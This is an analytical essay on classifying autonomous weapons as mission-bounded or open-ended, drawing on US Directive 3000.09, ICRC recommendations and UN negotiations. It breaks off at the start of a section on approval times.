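# Classifying battlefield autonomy as mission-bounded or open-ended

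## What makes a weapon mission-bounded or open-ended?

Some weapons can choose a target or finish an attack with no person giving instructions at that moment, but the people who launch them may have settled almost everything beforehand, or rather little. Suppose a warship's crew finds an enemy ship on radar and fires a missile at it. The missile flies for a few minutes, switches on its own sensor near the end, corrects its course and strikes the ship. Another crew sends a drone to search a stretch of countryside for anything that looks like a vehicle. The drone circles for an hour or two until its camera registers a matching shape, and then it dives. Neither crew can call its weapon back. The missile's crew knew which ship they were attacking, while the drone's crew knew only the kind of target they hoped to hit and the area it might be in, not which vehicle it would be or whether there would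 be one at all.

The missile is mission-bounded, meaning that before launch people set narrow limits on what it may attack, where and for how long. A weapon is open-ended when people leave it to determine, after launch, much of what, where, when or whether to attack. The drone falls somewhere between the two because its crew gave it an area and a kind of target. The two labels are an analyst's synthesis of ideas from military policy, the law of war and research on automation, not an official scale.

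### Autonomous, semi-autonomous, supervised

Governments use other terms, such as "lethal autonomous weapon", which has no common international definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The *Rolling text* (2025) from the treaty's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) provisionally describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention ("engage" means attack). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the negotiations ended in November 2026 with no firm commitment beyond more talks.

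The most widely used definitions come from a US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Under the current text, quoted in law professor Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is a type of autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and stop its attacks. The missile in the example is semi-autonomous. The drone is autonomous, and would also be operator-supervised if it had a working video link and a stop button.

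These definitions depend on target selection, the decision that a particular object will be attacked. Some critics have argued that any homing missile selects its target, because its sensor finds something to steer towards. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reply that this reading would make autonomous weapons some seventy years old and the whole debate pointless. Their example is the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship before they fired it. Scharre and Horowitz therefore define an autonomous weapon as one intended to attack targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged".

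If the test is what the operator had decided, the same hardware can be mission-bounded on one mission and open-ended on another. Paul Scharre's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) discusses the US sensor fuzed weapon, which an aircraft releases over a group of enemy tanks. It scatters small munitions with infrared sensors, each of which fires at a hot object beneath it. The pilot never decides which munition hits which tank, but Scharre still classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because the pilot has seen that group of tanks and chosen to attack it. He adds that if the same weapon were dropped blindly over an area where tanks might be, it would be selecting its own targets. A label such as "mission-bounded" therefore has to describe both the weapon and how it is used on a given mission.

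### Scales with a single axis

Many writers have tried to rank weapons by how much a person takes part in the attack, and the best-known ranking places the person in, on or out of a decision loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defines the three levels. With a human in the loop, a weapon selects targets and uses force only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both with no human input or interaction. Human Rights Watch (2013) later matched "on the loop" to the American term for supervised weapons and "out of the loop" to the American term for autonomous weapons, although the American term "autonomous" also covers supervised weapons.

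A longer list splits the same axis more finely. The roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted it from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program picks a target and a person has to approve it.
4. A program picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
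5. A program picks a target and starts the attack with nobody involved.

Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of such weapons, considers step 1 ideal and step 2 possibly acceptable, and rejects the rest. He objects to step 3, where a person must still give approval, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer proposes. He cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only approved recommendations became significantly less accurate. That finding is a good reason to distinguish the steps, since the loop scale would class steps 1, 2 and 3 all as "in the loop".

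Even so, the steps in Sharkey's list are less distinct than they look. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reproduce the list with small changes. Their step 4 is a weapon supervised by a person who can override it and abort the attack, with no mention of Sharkey's time limit on the veto. A weapon that allows a moment for a veto and one that allows ten minutes would both count as a 4. Human Rights Watch had the same problem with its own scale, and chose to count a weapon with a human on the loop as "fully autonomous" wherever the supervision is so limited that the human is out of the loop in practice.

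The larger problem with ranking weapons by human involvement is that the ranking doesn't show differences in what people left undecided at launch. A land mine and the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an armed drone that circles while searching and destroys itself in the attack), are both out of the loop, and both would be a 5 on Sharkey's list. A soldier chooses where the mine lies, and it stays there until something presses on it hard enough to set it off, whenever that happens. The Harpy's crew sends it to a general area, where it searches for radar signals that match its library and dives on the source. It attacks only radars and runs out of fuel within hours. The mine is therefore more limited than the Harpy in where it can strike, but less limited in what can set it off and when.

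Alwardt and Krüger (2016), in *Autonomy of Weapon Systems*, a paper from a Hamburg peace research institute, also find that the degree of human control is not enough to classify a weapon. They add two axes, the complexity of the environment and what they call system intelligence, and estimate scores for some weapons. An anti-personnel mine gets the lowest score for intelligence and the worst for control. A cruise missile, which flies on its own, gets the best score for control, the same as a weapon under remote control, because the top grade covers "hard-coded actions in advance" as well as steering from a distance. Instructions that people fix before launch therefore count as control. The idea of a mission-bounded weapon depends on counting them this way, and the loop scale has no category for them.

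### Scharre's three dimensions

Scharre, who had helped shape the US policy while at the Pentagon, made the best-known attempt to break up the single scale. He first set out his three dimensions in the 2014 article and gives a fuller account in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre 2015). He argues that people use the word "autonomy" for separate things that can vary independently.

The human-machine command relationship is whether the machine stops and waits for a person, runs while a person watches, or runs with nobody able to intervene. The machine's complexity is how it works inside. A trip wire or a toaster is "automatic", a programmable thermostat that follows rules is "automated", and some people keep "autonomous" for machines whose behaviour nobody could predict from their code, such as a robot that has taught itself to walk. Scharre concedes that these grades have no clear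 boundaries. The type of decision automated is the task the machine has taken over. A mine and a toaster are both simple switches that work with no human in the loop, but a mine is much more dangerous. A self-driving car may choose its route while the passenger chooses the destination.

In his 2015 *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, Scharre, then at the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the task a machine performs "the most important dimension of autonomy". If autonomy always belongs to some task, asking how autonomous a weapon is overall makes little sense, and he calls "full autonomy" a meaningless term. No machine performs every military task by itself, and even a weapon cut off from all communication works within limits that people set.

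That last remark is right, but his three dimensions provide no way to measure those limits. The Harpy automates target selection, and so would a hypothetical drone free to attack any vehicle in a whole province. The command relationship may be identical too. The two weapons differ in how large a choice people handed over to them.

Near the end of their paper, Scharre and Horowitz list features outside their framework that "may be equally if not more important", including whether the weapon can move, how wide an area it can patrol, whether it attacks objects or people, how cluttered its surroundings are and how much destruction it can cause. When they explain why a loitering munition is autonomous and a homing missile usually is not, the technical differences they point to are flight time and the area covered. Their classification therefore depends on time and area, although neither is a dimension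 of their framework.

A defender of the three dimensions could answer that a wider search area makes a weapon's autonomy more consequential without making the weapon more autonomous. That seems fair as a point about the word "autonomy", but it is also a reason to use a separate pair of terms for how much people decided in advance.

### Six questions to ask of a weapon

People always decide something about what an autonomous weapon will target. Sari describes a widespread working assumption that autonomous weapons do not define their own sets of targets. An operator might tell one to find enemy vehicles with certain characteristics, and the weapon then looks for vehicles that fit. His shorter essay *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), written for the Lieber Institute, a law of war institute at a US military academy, lists what people contribute before activation. They choose the criteria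 for a category of targets, build the profile that the weapon will compare with its sensor readings, and set how close a match must be. When a weapon "selects" a target, then, its software is completing a choice that people began. It is useful to ask how much of that choice they left to the software, which breaks down into six questions.

| Dimension | Question | Bounded answer | Open-ended answer |
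|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Who picks the particular object to attack? | A person picks it, or picks a specific group, before launch | The weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile |
| Target class breadth | How many kinds of object match the target profile? | One or a few, such as certain air-defence radars | Many, such as any vehicle |
| Geographic box | Within what area may the weapon search and attack? | A small area that its users know well | A wide area, or one with no firm edge |
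| Loiter time | How long can the weapon search before it must attack, return or end its flight? | Seconds or minutes | Many hours, or no set limit |
| Abort | Can a person or a preset rule stop the attack after launch? | Yes, in time to matter | No |
| Retasking | Can the target or task change after launch, and who changes it? | No, or only on a person's order | Yes, and the weapon's software makes the change |

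The target profile in the second row is the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target, such as a radar signal or the image of a tank. The campaign group Article 36, which published *Target profiles* (2020), has proposed the target profile as a building block for defining these weapons. The rows come from different sources. Target selection is central to the American definitions, and the Red Cross wants states to limit target class, area and time, among other things. Abort comes from the part of Scharre's command relationship that concerns intervention. Retasking has the least precedent. Scharre and Horowitz mention it only as a way guided weapons differ from each other, giving the example of a Tomahawk version that operators can send to a new target in flight.

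The missile from the opening example gets a bounded answer in every row except one, because nobody can abort the attack. This matters less than it does for the drone, because the crew fired the missile at one ship, in one direction, for a flight of a few minutes. Nobody can abort the drone's attack either, but the drone searches for a long time for a broad class of targets, and its crew doesn't know which vehicle it will attack. How much one open-ended answer matters therefore depends on the answers in the other rows.

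The table deliberately has no row for Scharre's complexity of the machine, because a weapon can be open-ended without being sophisticated. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on enemy radars. The HARM covers up to 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless the crew already has a radar to fire at. The Harpy covers up to 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour and can stay up for at least 2.7 hours, long enough to search for a target. Scharre had noted in 2014 that the seekers need not differ much. Most of the Harpy's extra open-endedness comes from its time in the air and the instruction to search an area. Better software can even help keep a weapon mission-bounded. A missile that uses image recognition to hit only the ship its crew chose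 is more sophisticated than its predecessors and just as firmly mission-bounded. The distinction between capability and latitude also matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human direction.

Complexity still matters when a weapon can keep learning after deployment. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes machine learning systems that people freeze before use from those that keep learning in the field. A system that keeps learning soon differs from the one people tested. If such a weapon updated its own target profile, it might attack using a different profile from the one its users approved before launch. Its target class could then widen during the mission without anyone deciding that it should.

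## Which rules already limit weapons along these dimensions?

No treaty covers autonomous weapons as a class. The law of war applies to them as it does to any weapon, but it has no general rule on how wide an area a drone may search or for how long. The most detailed limits of that sort are in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which also supplies the American definitions. The directive sets conditions on time, area and stopping an attack, but it binds only American forces, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

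### Time in 2012, area in 2023

The original version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) restricted only how long a weapon's attacks could take. A weapon had to complete them in a timeframe "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it couldn't, it had to break off or get further input from its operator before continuing. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this rule and extends it to "geographic area" and to other environmental and operational constraints.

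Suppose a crew sends a drone to spend two hours searching one valley for vehicles, with no radio link. The 2012 directive would require the drone to abort after two hours. The 2023 directive would also require it to abort if a navigation fault carried it into the next valley. Because the drone can't ask the crew for instructions, it needs a preset rule that ends its flight or at least prevents it from attacking.

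Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the directive's new text, points out that the area condition is new and concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "unbounded in time and geography". He is right that somebody now has to set both limits, but the directive sets no maximum for either. If a commander intends a drone to search a whole province for a day, the drone complies by staying within that area and time, so a quite open-ended mission can still satisfy the rule.

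The wording is also loose because the limits apply to completing an "engagement", which the directive doesn't define. Scharre reads them as limits on the weapon's whole operation, which seems the sensible reading. Read narrowly, they don't yet apply to a loitering munition that has circled for hours without finding anything, because it hasn't begun an engagement. The department also softened the standard of proof in 2023. Testing and training now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will stay within the limits, whereas the 2012 directive required them to "ensure" it.

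### Appropriate levels of human judgment

One general requirement of the directive has stayed the same since 2012. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term", because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Human judgment in this sense means that people take part in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and it doesn't require manual control.

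This is close to the idea of a mission-bounded weapon, since people can exercise the judgment before launch. A crew that studies a valley, confirms that no civilians are driving there and sends in a drone for an hour has exercised that judgment without choosing any particular vehicle as a target. But the phrase sets no minimum, so a commander could not use it to work out whether ten hours over a busy town would be too long.

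Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In a June 2026 NOTUS news report, *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it allows weapons with a human out of the loop after senior officials have reviewed them.

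American allies use similar phrases. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase refers to time, area or kind of target.

### Review instead of a ban

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before forces field it. It does not ban any type of weapon outright, although some news reports have said it does. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will keep to its time and area limits, that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. These requirements are in the later parts of the directive, reproduced in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an unofficial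 archive copy.

Four kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed ships and vehicles, again by firing only at equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

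Target selection therefore decides most cases. A weapon sent against a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous. If the operator names only a model of tank, that is not a "specific target group", and the weapon needs senior review unless another exemption covers it. The meaning of "select" is still disputed, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

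The directive deals with the breadth of target classes mainly by treating people differently from equipment. A supervised defence system that fires at people loses its exemption but is not forbidden. Since 2023, officials must review an approved weapon again if its developers change its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential". Developers can no longer get a weapon approved for attacking radars and then greatly widen its list of targets under the same approval.

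The 2023 text has a looser abort requirement for defensive weapons. Under the 2012 text, a supervised system could skip senior review only if it was in the same place as the people it defended. Scharre explains that this meant someone could walk over and shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text drops that condition. Operators must still be able to intervene, but they may rely on a network to do it.

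The newer version also drops a rule about lost communications. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle could not start choosing new targets when its link failed. That rule is the closest either version comes to a rule on retasking. Dropping it may make little practical difference, because a drone designed to find its own targets when an enemy jams it has an autonomous mode, and now needs senior approval for that reason.

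The directive doesn't cover mines, although an ordinary mine has no time limit. Human Rights Watch (2023) also objected that the new text still let the department waive senior review in some cases and left key terms ambiguous. The Deputy Secretary of Defense grants the waivers for urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report every waiver, which lets lawmakers object but doesn't limit what the weapon may do.

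### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, covers the use of AI in national security. It gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and orders a review every year after that. The memorandum does not mention limits on time or area. Its policy is to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to ensure that AI systems are controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and correct them as needed. A new directive could meet that definition by requiring an abort function but no geographic limit.

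Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later. He credited the 2023 directive with keeping weapons "geographically delimited in use" and open to termination. He argued that if a rushed update weakened those safeguards, American weapons could kill American or allied troops or local civilians. A host country might respond by restricting US access to its bases or airspace, and an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident to provoke that response. He doubted that anyone could analyse these risks properly within 90 days. He asked six questions, including what safeguards would protect local civilians and whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory. He requested answers by 26 June, and told NOTUS the following week that he had heard nothing from Hegseth's office.

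Outsiders can't easily judge how much a rewrite would loosen the policy in practice. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has revealed little about which weapons have gone through review. Michael Horowitz, Scharre's co-author on the 2015 paper, worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official and told NOTUS that he was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That seems a good answer to the fear of malfunctions, but a weapon can reliably strike whatever matches its target profile across a whole province. Horowitz also thinks Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

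*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that software that combines sensor feeds increasingly chooses targets before any drone takes off. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover that software too. Otherwise a weapon could count as semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, even if the operator had only accepted a program's suggestion.

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. A search in early December found no new text, though one may exist. The law requires the department to notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, so they could see a new version before the public does. The 2023 wording on area, time and termination remains the latest known.

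Congress may set its own limits. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the bill would write the 2023 review process into law. It would also require weapons to allow supervision by human operators, include a way to intervene or terminate, have a fail-safe that enables manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. Taken literally, these requirements are stricter than the directive on aborting an attack. A drone with no radio link can meet the directive's rule by aborting at a preset time, but nobody can supervise it or take manual control. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer of 2026 it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

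### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, took a firmer position in 2021 and repeated it in October 2025 and March 2026. Its main concern is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. It recommends that states adopt binding rules, including bans on autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people and on those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. The second ban would probably cover a weapon that kept changing its own target profile in the field.

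For the remaining autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, the scale of its use, and the situations in which forces use it. It also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time. These proposals cover the dimensions of target class breadth, loiter time, geographic box and abort. They also cover scale and situation of use, which are not among the dimensions, but include no separate limit on retasking.

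The ICRC gives no figures in hours or kilometres either, but it says the limits must be tight enough for a person to exercise judgment and control over a specific attack. A province-wide search lasting a day would satisfy the American directive if a commander intended it, but it would probably fail the ICRC's test, because no commander could assess in advance everything the weapon might find.

The ICRC also suggests that states could, for example, restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and restrict use to places without civilians. A drone that attacks any vehicle would violate the target restriction. A civilian lorry carrying shells is also a lawful target, but its status depends on what it is carrying that day, which the drone's software can't determine from an image. The restriction would rule out some lawful attacks so that the weapon doesn't make that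 judgment.

### The UN expert group and the Review Conference

The expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had accepted similar limits in a much weaker form. Its 2023 report, adopted by consensus, recommended that states limit, when necessary, the types of target a system can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. A state that saw no need for limits had no duty to set any. The group adopted another report in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a newsletter that favours a treaty, calls that report "heavily watered-down" and attributes this to Russia and the United States.

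States then met in Geneva for the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on Saturday 21 November 2026. By Løvold's account, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. By Thursday evening the draft had "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by 3:30. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

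Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more here than changing the verb, because any limit on target class, area or time would be a restriction. The earlier wording would therefore have obliged states to discuss such limits. Under the agreed wording, states may still write limits into the instrument but don't have to, and the instrument's legal force is unsettled. Russia and the United States can each veto any later move towards binding rules.

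### The case for and against binding rules

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, they worry about weapons failing in operation and about who would answer for an unlawful killing. They also doubt that such weapons could comply with the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians, or the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. At the conference, Pakistan argued that the convention's credibility depended on the decision. Campaigners stressed that armies are already using the technology, so every year of talks leaves civilians exposed to it.

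The United States opposes a ban. Its officials argue that automated identification and targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce harm to civilians, and that the country may have to build autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Supporters also expect these weapons to work where an enemy has jammed communications. Russia has long held that existing law is sufficient. Its head of delegation in Geneva reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

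The accuracy argument has some force against a total ban, but much less against limits on what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. A drone confined to one valley and one type of armoured vehicle can still use the most accurate guidance available. Jamming is a better objection, but to one particular limit. If the law required that a person be able to stop every attack, forces could not lawfully use these weapons where communications are jammed, which is where they most want them. A preset time limit would still work there, which is a reason for an abort rule to allow either a human stop or a time limit.

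The hardest argument to answer is that a limit only one side observes puts that side at a disadvantage. A treaty would help only if states could check that others were complying. The limits discussed here are unusually hard to check, since the same hardware can be mission-bounded one day and open-ended the next. An inspector can count missiles, but could examine a drone without learning how large an area its crew will set for the next launch. States might find it easier to agree on features built into the hardware, such as a timer that no crew can override.

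The table below leaves out the November decision, which sets no limits. Every text mentions time, and all but the oldest mention area. The American texts mostly require that limits exist, whereas the ICRC asks for tight limits. None of the later texts has a rule on retasking in flight.

| Dimension | Department of Defense, 2012 | Department of Defense, 2023 | Senate committee bill, 2026 | ICRC, 2021 | UN expert group, 2023 |
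|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Senior review if the weapon selects its own targets, with exemptions | Same, with wider exemptions for defensive systems | Would make the 2023 review law and require records of target selection | Allowed within the limits below | Allowed within existing law |
| Target class breadth | Exempt defensive systems may not select people | Exempt defensive systems may attack equipment only; new review if targets change substantially | As in the 2023 review | No attacks on people; limits on types of object | Limit when necessary |
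| Geographic box | None | The area that commanders and operators intend | As in the 2023 review | Limit tight enough for human judgment of a specific attack | Limit when necessary |
| Loiter time | The timeframe that commanders and operators intend | Same | As in the 2023 review | Limit tight enough for human judgment of a specific attack | Limit when necessary |
| Abort | Stop or ask the operator if the weapon cannot keep to its timeframe | Same, extended to area and other constraints | A way to intervene or terminate, plus a fail-safe for manual control | Supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | None among the recommended limits |
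| Retasking | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles may not choose new targets after losing their link | No rule for changes in flight | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

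## Who chooses the target, and from how wide a class?

An attack is a series of steps, and people can take some of them while software takes the others. Armed forces call the series a "kill chain" or a "detect-to-engage" sequence. Writers divide it in different ways, but six steps are enough to show where a person's choice can fall. For an air-defence crew, they might go like this:

1. Detect: the radar picks up an echo.
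2. Classify: the echo's size and speed fit an aircraft and not a flock of birds.
3. Identify: the aircraft belongs to the enemy and isn't an airliner.
4. Select: this aircraft is the one to attack.
5. Approve: a person with the authority to do so confirms the attack.
6. Strike: a missile launches and steers itself to the aircraft.

Computers have handled the early steps of targeting for nearly seventy years. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes SAGE, the network that directed American air defences from the late 1950s. Its computers combined reports from many radars into tracks and showed operators which defences were in range. The operators then selected targets and ordered attacks. Later, SAGE could send updates directly to the firing units without a person relaying them.

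American policy depends on the fourth step. Under the glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself over the last stretch, as long as an operator controls the decision to select. The glossary defines target selection as the "identification" of a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". In such a weapon, software may identify a tank as a possible target, but only a person may identify it as one to attack. On a screen the difference can be small. If the software draws a box around a tank and ranks it first, and the operator clicks on the box, the directive treats the operator as having selected the tank, although the software did most of the work of singling it out.

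### Where the human choice falls

| What the person chooses | What the weapon settles | Example | American label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | How to reach it | A homing missile fired at a ship on radar | Semi-autonomous |
| One group | Which member each munition hits | A sensor fuzed weapon released over a formation of tanks | Semi-autonomous |
| A place and a kind of object | Whether anything there matches, and which match to hit | A munition sent to search an area for missile launchers | Autonomous |
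| Only when to launch | What kind of object to attack as well | None in service that is publicly known | Autonomous |

A weapon fired at one object can hit another. Some homing missiles switch on their seekers only in flight. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the "acquisition basket", the area the seeker covers when it switches on. If a fishing boat is sailing beside a targeted warship, the seeker may detect both, and the crew's choice then no longer determines which one the missile hits.

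When a person picks a group of targets, the weapon selects the individual targets within it. The sensor fuzed weapon, an American anti-tank bomb, scatters 40 small munitions over an area of up to about 1,500 by 500 feet, and each searches for its own vehicle to attack. The pilot doesn't know which tanks will survive, but knows that enemy tanks are there.

A person who picks only a place and a kind of object doesn't know which particular objects the weapon will attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, American developers built a munition called LOCAAS to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It searched an assigned area and attacked whatever matched its library of approved targets. According to Work, it passed its tests, but the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high.

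Every autonomous weapon in Work's survey attacks only classes of target that people have coded into it. But the person who launches a weapon may not have written the code and may not know what it will match. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), activating a weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy military vehicles could trigger a strike would be an indiscriminate attack, which the law of war forbids. If a crew is to choose the place and the kind of object to attack, and not only when to launch, it has to understand the weapon's target profile.

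### "Select" and "specific target groups"

The American definitions cause the most argument where a person picks a group and the munitions divide it among themselves. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes that each munition "selects and engages a specific target in the group without human intervention", which sounds like an autonomous weapon. Some readers of the 2012 directive concluded that such weapons were against the policy because the operator hadn't selected the individual targets. Work replies that the directive also lets an operator select "specific target groups", and on the wording he is right. Once a person approves an attack on a group, the weapon may destroy any member of it and remain semi-autonomous.

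This makes the definition of a group important, but the 2012 text didn't give one. Scharre (2023) writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, his annotated copy of the directive, that the term had caused "considerable confusion", and he calls the 2023 definition the most significant clarification in the new text. A specific target group is now "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, doesn't count. Without that exclusion, an operator could have "selected" every enemy tank in a country and called the weapon semi-autonomous.

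The word "target" could have created the same loophole. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, counts an area as a target. If the directive used the word that way, an operator who picked a valley would have selected a target, and a drone that attacked everything in the valley would be semi-autonomous. The United States recorded a reservation to the NATO definition because its own is narrower. It defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the enemy, which seems to rule out the valley.

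Tan points out that the directive still doesn't say how tightly bound a group must be. He imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. Tan thinks that letting the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be accountable for an unlawful one.

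The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered American service in the early 1980s and never saw combat, suggests an answer. It was meant for an enemy ship whose position the crew knew only roughly. If it found nothing at the expected spot, it would search the area that the ship could have reached since launch. The crew would have a particular ship in mind, but Work lists the missile among the autonomous weapons that search an area. The same applies to drones hunting scattered tanks. A tank can be recognised as part of a formation by its place beside the others, but not once the formation scatters. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can be 10 kilometres away in 20 minutes. The software can then match only the model of tank, and the directive says that a model is not a group. If a reconnaissance drone had followed each tank and kept sending the tank's position, the attacking drones could still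 find the tanks the operator chose.

### Weapons that doctrine keeps semi-autonomous

Tan also argues that some weapons can act alone and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. His main example is the Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril. The drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate group attacks. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on whether to attack. Forces therefore reportedly use the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon, although it could operate autonomously.

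The definition allows this because it covers any weapon "intended" to attack only what an operator has selected. Relying on doctrine isn't new, since homing missiles already depend on their crews' tactics to keep the wrong ship out of the seeker's view. As a safeguard, the directive requires officials to document, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon's intended use exempts it from senior review. It also bars commanders from using or modifying a weapon beyond the exemptions without specific approval.

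Those safeguards work only if people follow them under pressure. A crew whose radio link keeps failing has a strong reason to let the drone finish the attack on its own, and changing a permission in software may take far less effort than rebuilding a missile. A classification should therefore note when only a rule stops a weapon from selecting its own targets.

### The case for broad definitions

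A stricter definition could require a person to select every individual target. Work argues that this would be unworkable. A sensor fuzed weapon releases 40 munitions that attack within seconds, so supervising each one would take 40 operators. Commanders might instead turn to unguided weapons, which nobody has ever held to such a standard and which can do more harm to civilians. Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their aim points.

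He also denies that a person's choice guarantees accuracy. He cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan, which found that misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused and that human operators made most of those mistakes. Defining a group by numbers would have its own problems. If a group meant at most ten vehicles within 500 metres, an eleventh tank in a column would change the weapon's legal label without changing the crew's judgment.

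These arguments are convincing for a group that an operator has located and chosen. They are weaker for a weapon that searches an area for a kind of object, because the operator hasn't judged any particular target. Such a weapon would still be acceptable under Work's proposed principles. Under one of them, human judgment is sufficient whenever the weapon's selection of a target follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. Almost every launch follows from a human decision, so that principle rules out very little. The real limit is another of his principles, which requires weapons to stay within bounds of space and time that people have authorised.

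### Approval in seconds

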